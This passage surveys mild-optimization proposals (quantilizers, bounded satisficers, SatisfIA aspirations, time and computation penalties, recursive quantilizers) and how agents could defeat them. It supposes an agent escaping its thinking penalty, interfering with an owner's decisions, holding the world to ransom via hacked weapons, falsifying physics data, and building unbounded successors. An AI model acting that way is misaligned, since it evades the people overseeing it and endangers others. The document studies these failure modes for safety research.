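A very cautious filter also loosens the limit on expected cost. If it removes plans with a total probability of r, every remaining plan becomes 1/(1 − r) times as likely, and the limit rises from 1/q to 1/(q(1 − r)) times the expected cost under the original γ. Removing half of the plans, measured by probability, therefore doubles the limit on any kind of harm that the filter wasn't designed to catch.

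If γ is a learned model, cleaning the training records isn't enough, because the model can give weight to simple behaviour that appears in no record, as Cohen and colleagues showed. The filter has to check the plans the model proposes. For some plans, such as training a network on U, nobody can yet tell in advance whether they belong to M.

### Leaving out the top of the ranking

If M ranks highest, designers might not need to recognize its plans, because they could skip the top of the ranking. A LessWrong reader asked in 2023 why quantilizers don't do this, for instance by drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

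Let t be the fraction that the agent skips. It then draws from plans with a total probability of q − t, so it can make each plan up to 1/(q − t) times as likely as under γ, and its expected cost can be up to 1/(q − t) times that of γ. With q = 0.1 and t = 0.01, the limit is 11.1 times instead of 10. The guarantee gets slightly worse, although the actual risk may fall to nothing. In the garage with 10,000 equally likely plans, of which ten launch a maximizer, the result for a 0.1-quantilizer depends on where those ten rank:

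| Rank of the ten plans | Nothing skipped | Top 0.1% skipped | Top 1% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 20 | 1% | 1.01% | 0 |
| 101 to 110 | 1% | 1.01% | 1.11% |

So the cut helps only if designers know roughly where M lies. The cost bound has to hold for every possible cost function, including one that puts all the harm just below the cut. Under that cost function, the agent gives up its best plans and is no safer.

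Designers who know more about the errors in U can do better. One reply to the reader's question explained that if the gap between U and V grows fast enough towards the top of the ranking, the best policy can be to leave out the top plans. If designers knew exactly how V and the errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the plan there. But small mistakes in that knowledge sometimes change the best percentile a lot. Without it, always using a fixed percentile is a bad idea. In the garage, it would make one plan 10,000 times as likely as under γ, and if that plan were in M, the agent would launch a maximizer on every job.

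Another reply accepted cutting the top plans for a task like stacking blocks, where a plan at the 99th percentile is good enough and most disasters come from plans at the 99.99th. But curing cancer requires the AI to do something unlikely. If only plans in M succeed at such a task, an agent that skips the top plans is left with plans that fail.

### Counting a successor against the agent's own limit

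Yudkowsky suggests on Arbital that a successor could count as mild only if it were as mild as the agent that built it. This condition would apply directly to the successor. The agent would also reject a plan likely to produce strong optimizers by accident.

For a quantilizer, the inheritance test from the Crappy Optimizer Theorem gives this rule an exact form. Let γ describe whole courses of action, whoever carries them out. The agent may build a successor only if that successor, together with anything it builds in turn, never makes a course of action more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. Any course of action x can then come about in two ways:

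- The agent carries out x itself, with a probability of at most γ(x)/q, as usual.
- The agent builds a successor, with probability s, and the successor carries out x with a probability of at most γ(x)/q.

The total is at most (1 + s)·γ(x)/q, so the expected cost is at most twice the usual limit, however many generations follow (ignoring the small rescaling from rejecting plans). This bound is much stronger than a limit on the chance of drawing from M, because it also limits what happens after a successor takes over.

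The test is hard to apply because someone has to predict how likely the successor is to take each action, and the successor may be more capable than whoever is predicting. The successor also can't take any action to which γ gives no probability, which rules out much of what people would want a more capable successor for. Yudkowsky doesn't offer a measure. He expects progress to come mainly from the mathematics of idealized agents, since these failures are hard to produce in current machine learning systems or to represent faithfully in a toy problem.

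Computation is easier to measure than optimization. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) considers penalizing an agent for the computation it uses. It compares the agent to someone at a slot machine that prints tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. Each ticket costs c, and the player can stop at any time and cash in the best ticket so far for its face value. If the best ticket is worth x, buying one more raises that value by (1 − x)²/2 on average, which is worthwhile only if it exceeds c. The player should stop at the first ticket above 1 − √(2c).

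If a ticket costs 0.005, the stopping point is 0.9. The player maximizes the expected payoff after costs, yet ends up with a random ticket from the top tenth, as a 0.1-quantilizer would. If tickets are free, the player keeps buying and is no longer mild.

An agent could avoid the charge for thinking by moving its computation somewhere the charge doesn't apply. Kinniment hopes the charge will partly prevent this. Until the agent first escapes, the charge still applies, so the agent takes the first action that is good enough, which probably isn't an escape if many other actions are good enough. But an agent that escapes goes back to maximizing at the next step. If the chance of escape is the same at each step, the agent is almost certain to escape eventually, like a satisficer that might rewrite itself at any decision.

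Partly escaping the penalty on thinking lets the agent search harder, which makes it more likely to find another way out. The agent could therefore change abruptly from mild to maximizing. To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover thinking by helpers and successors, but not all future human thinking. Kinniment considers such a penalty very difficult to specify and doesn't expect a straightforward version to keep real agents mild.

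### Assuming the worst outside familiar territory

The commenter who argued that γ(M) ≤ ε/L proposed a safeguard that doesn't need to identify optimizers. Designers draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar states of the world and familiar policies. The agent assumes that U is roughly right within these boundaries. For any state or policy outside them, it assumes that U could be badly wrong, as an infrafunction agent does for actions that are rare under γ.

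Suppose the garage's agent allows for a loss of 100 whenever the world leaves familiar territory. Its search program has a 99.9% chance of getting the car painted but a 50% chance of leaving familiar territory, so its worst-case value is about −49. Two coats of paint have a 97% chance of success and a 0.01% chance of leaving familiar territory, so their worst-case value is 0.96. The agent rejects the program because of the risk of leaving familiar territory, without having to classify the program.

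The boundaries have to be simple because the designers must teach them from an abstract description or from a few examples, nearly all of which lie inside the boundaries. Simple boundaries also give a strong search less to exploit. The designers can adjust the pessimism region by region, which the commenter considers much neater than trying to store the same information in γ.

The drawback is that people cross boundaries too. Suppose the garage's owner is about to install a new kind of robot that has a 20% chance of taking the garage into unfamiliar territory. The agent counts this as an expected loss of 20, far more than a paint job is worth, so it has a strong reason to cancel the order unless interfering with the owner would itself cross a boundary.

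Pessimism about the state of the world lets the agent detect a dangerous successor during planning, because it covers the successor's actions along with all other consequences. It therefore also covers the owner's decisions. Pessimism about only the agent's own policies would leave out the owner's decisions, but the commenter doubts that designers can exclude them and still guard against successors. Kinniment's penalty for thinking has the same problem, since both proposals need a way to hold the agent responsible for its helpers but not for people.

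### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

A satisficer accepts a maximizer because the satisficer sets no upper limit on expected utility. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer caps the utility function and requires expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the agent counts at most 9 paperclips and aims for an expected utility between 8 and 8.9. It would reject a paperclip maximizer that would almost certainly make 9, because the expected utility would be above that range.

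This leads to odd behaviour. An agent that could easily make 9 paperclips has to make sure it isn't too likely to succeed. It might make 9 and then randomly throw them all away with a probability of 0.05, which gives an expected utility of 8.55. It might also launch the paperclip maximizer with a probability of 0.95 and otherwise do nothing, because the expected utility is practically the same. Like an ordinary satisficer, it can also become a maximizer of something else, such as cream cheese, as long as it still delivers 8 paperclips.

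The cap on utility makes the mixture with the paperclip maximizer possible. Suppose instead that every paperclip counted, that the maximizer would make a million, and that nothing the agent did could yield a negative number of paperclips. The agent could then launch the maximizer with a probability of at most 8.9 in a million, since any higher probability would push the expected number of paperclips above the limit of 8.9. An upper limit on the expected value of an uncapped quantity therefore limits the probability of launching a maximizer of that quantity, and limits it more the further the maximizer would overshoot, but it does not restrict launching a maximizer of something else.

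SatisfIA, the research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, builds agents around targets of this kind, which it calls aspirations. In the basic version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. The project's introduction explains that the number alone isn't enough, because an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose randomly between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right average.

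The project's algorithm therefore looks for moderate actions and adjusts its aim after every step. In one of its examples, an agent shops for apples at a market that sells packs of three. It can walk there or take public transport, which arrives before closing time with a probability of 2/3. Suppose it should bring back 3 apples on average:

1. If it buys one or two packs on arrival, public transport yields between 2 and 4 apples on average. The target of 3 is halfway between them.
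2. If the agent arrives in time, it can bring home between 3 and 6 apples. It keeps its aim halfway, so the new target is 4.5.
3. It tosses a coin between one pack and two.

The average is 2/3 · 4.5 = 3, as required. The project proved that this works whenever the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a user could ask for ten apples or oranges in total at no more than one euro each. At every step, the algorithm picks one candidate action freely and mixes it with others that pull the expected totals back towards the target, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as the target allows. The running time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions in the model and polynomially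 with the number of quantities.

Dima and colleagues' agent can start as a satisficer, with a target range from some minimum up to the highest achievable total. As the agent acts, the algorithm may shrink the range until its top is below that maximum. They say the agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. A modified version for a single quantity behaves like a quantilizer, though the original agent isn't one.

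The agent can use safety criteria to make the free choice. One possible criterion is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it tried or malfunctioned, and another is how far it departs from a trusted policy. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these criteria. They would have the agent choose at random and use the criteria to adjust the odds, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

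Simple rules meant to keep an agent mild can push it to extremes. The project's introduction describes an agent that needs 14 apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it has to keep its remaining target away from the extremes of what is achievable, it harvests the maximum on the first two days. If it has to keep each day's harvest away from the extremes instead, it puts off harvesting for four days and then rushes.

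The project mostly hasn't covered successors so far. Its introduction acknowledges that an agent might cause others to maximize something, and that preventing this would take a further rule. The project's reply to a reader also warns that unsafe ways to meet a target may be too common for a random choice among all the ways to be safe. The project assumes that the decision algorithm is fixed by hand and never learned, which keeps the algorithm from drifting during training but doesn't stop the agent from building something else.

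Heitzig's more recent work brings back an objective function. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) has an AI try to increase a measure of how well people can attain their goals, whatever those goals are. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive such a measure from a list of desirable properties. Someone who can choose with certainty among k different goals has log₂ k bits of power. The total over people and time gives more weight to those with little power, so the AI can't make up for disempowering some people by greatly empowering others.

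The AI maximizes this total only softly, and a number β sets how strongly it favors better actions. If one action is certain to lead to a state one bit better than the result of another, the AI is 2^β times as likely to take it. It is twice as likely when β = 1 and 1,024 times as likely when β = 10. An infinite β would make the AI a maximizer, and the 2025 paper keeps β finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization.

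β resembles a quantilizer's q, but the rule has no base distribution. With β = 10, an action that scores two bits better is about a million times as likely as its alternative, even if no human would ever take it, so the cost bound doesn't apply. The rule also doesn't count a successor's β against a plan, except through the successor's effect on measured human power. Any safety therefore has to come mostly from the measure itself. Heitzig and Potham argue that it gives an AI reasons to accept correction, follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. Their evidence so far is a set of simplified situations, and they leave tests of the approach to a companion paper.

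### Learning the base distribution by quantilizing

Every quantilizer needs a base distribution that is safe enough, but designers may not know of one. Abram Demski suggested in 2018 that the AI could learn it. The AI would search through candidate distributions for one that fits people's feedback, but a strong search might find a distribution that only looks safe. So the AI would quantilize this search too. That requires a safe distribution over distributions, which the AI would also have to learn, and so on without end.

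To keep the levels manageable, the AI would learn one idea of what makes a problem-solving method trustworthy and apply it at every level. It would start with very broad assumptions, hardly optimize at all, and ask people questions. If it learned that secretly launching a strong optimizer is a bad way to solve problems, it would apply that lesson to plans, to distributions over plans, and to its own search methods. Demski called the idea loose and fairly hopeless but wanted to see where it led.

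Demski thought the most serious obstacle was that people would struggle to judge anything above the first level or two. To approve a distribution, they would have to look at typical and unusual members, be sure that these were representative, and check that the code wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. He thought this would take a massive advance in making AI systems understandable.

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* gives a more definite version. The AI draws from a population of question-answering systems. It asks one system which distribution over such systems is safe, and asks another how to score them. It then quantilizes over that distribution using those scores to get a new population, and repeats until the population stops changing. No system evaluates itself, so one can catch another's mistakes. The AI takes human feedback literally in the first round and may interpret it more intelligently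 in later rounds.

By the end of the post, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point. One reason is that the risks build up, as they do when each successor draws from its predecessor's behaviour. If the original distribution has a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe and q is 0.1, each round can multiply that probability by up to ten, so the upper bound reaches 100% after six rounds. The hope is that each round also gets better at recognizing catastrophes. If the first round has a 1% risk and every later round has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2%. Demski suggests requiring something like this, but the earlier systems would have to estimate the risk, and a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

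A poor choice in one round also affects every later round, because if the AI draws a system with bad values, that system helps choose the next population, and nothing guarantees a correction. Demski points out that many sets of values are self-consistent and would keep reproducing themselves. If systems with the wrong values are more common than the well-fitting ones the AI needs to find, then c is greater than q and the bound rules nothing out.

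In the comments, he proposed drawing only systems that are close to the current one. The designers would then need to assume only that catastrophic changes are rare among small changes. But a system might differ from a good one in a single answer, its preference for a successor with the opposite values. A measure of closeness would therefore have to compare the successors the systems choose, the successors those choose, and so on, and each extra generation makes sampling harder. Recursive quantilization is meant to supply a safe γ for the quantilizer, but doing so raises the same successor problem that the quantilizer has.

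### Less time and fewer actions

The remaining proposals reduce what the agent is able to do, for example by limiting how long it works. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a reason to expect the effects of self-modification to get worse with time. It considers an agent that discounts future utility and is satisfied with any policy within ε of the best. Such an agent may accept a change to itself that does harm only later, because the later harm looks small from the start. The paper proves that the agent's expected utility from step t onwards can worsen by at most ε/d^(t − 1), where d is the discount factor per step, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − d). If ε is 0.1 and d is 0.9, the limit is 0.26 at step 10. By step 45 it reaches the maximum of 10, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

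A forum proposal from 2019 has the agent limit its own time. The agent chooses a time T to maximize U(T) − λT, where U(T) is the utility of the world at time T and λ is the penalty per unit of time. If U runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, the agent never has a reason to work for more than 100 hours. The penalty applies to physical time, so handing the work to a helper doesn't avoid it.

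Within those hours, though, the agent is still a maximizer, and the deadline gives it a reason to act quickly. One reader imagined an AI that has to get a simple widget made. Ordering the parts would take weeks, but the factory would work nonstop if the AI hacked into nuclear weapons and held the world to ransom. The agent also has no reason to care what its helpers do after T.

The proposal addresses this by rewarding the agent if a person shown the world at time T would agree that the AI, its subagents and its successors were all switched off, and that the world was in no greater danger than before. The same reader objected that harmless-looking arrangements could still cause a disaster later. For instance, the AI might alter physics data so that people would run a dangerous experiment they believed was safe. The reader added that a large enough λ would make the AI safe but also useless.

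Designers can also restrict the available actions. One commenter's example is a coffee-making robot that people steer with a joystick, succeeding about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer then draws from the best quarter of their attempts. None of those people used the joystick to launch a search program, so γ(M) is close to zero. But the joystick doesn't rule out such a plan, since a robot that can move around a kitchen might also walk to a computer and type. The robot is safe because it has few possible actions and an ordinary task, and it would no longer be safe if it had to find a cure that no human had found.

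A reader of *Recursive Quantilizers II* suggested a compromise in which the AI acts freely only in situations on an approved list and follows a safe, simple policy everywhere else. People would lengthen the list as they gained confidence. If the list is too short, the AI fails at its task, which people can see and correct before they extend the list. But a list that is too long could include a situation in which the AI can build a successor that isn't bound by the list.
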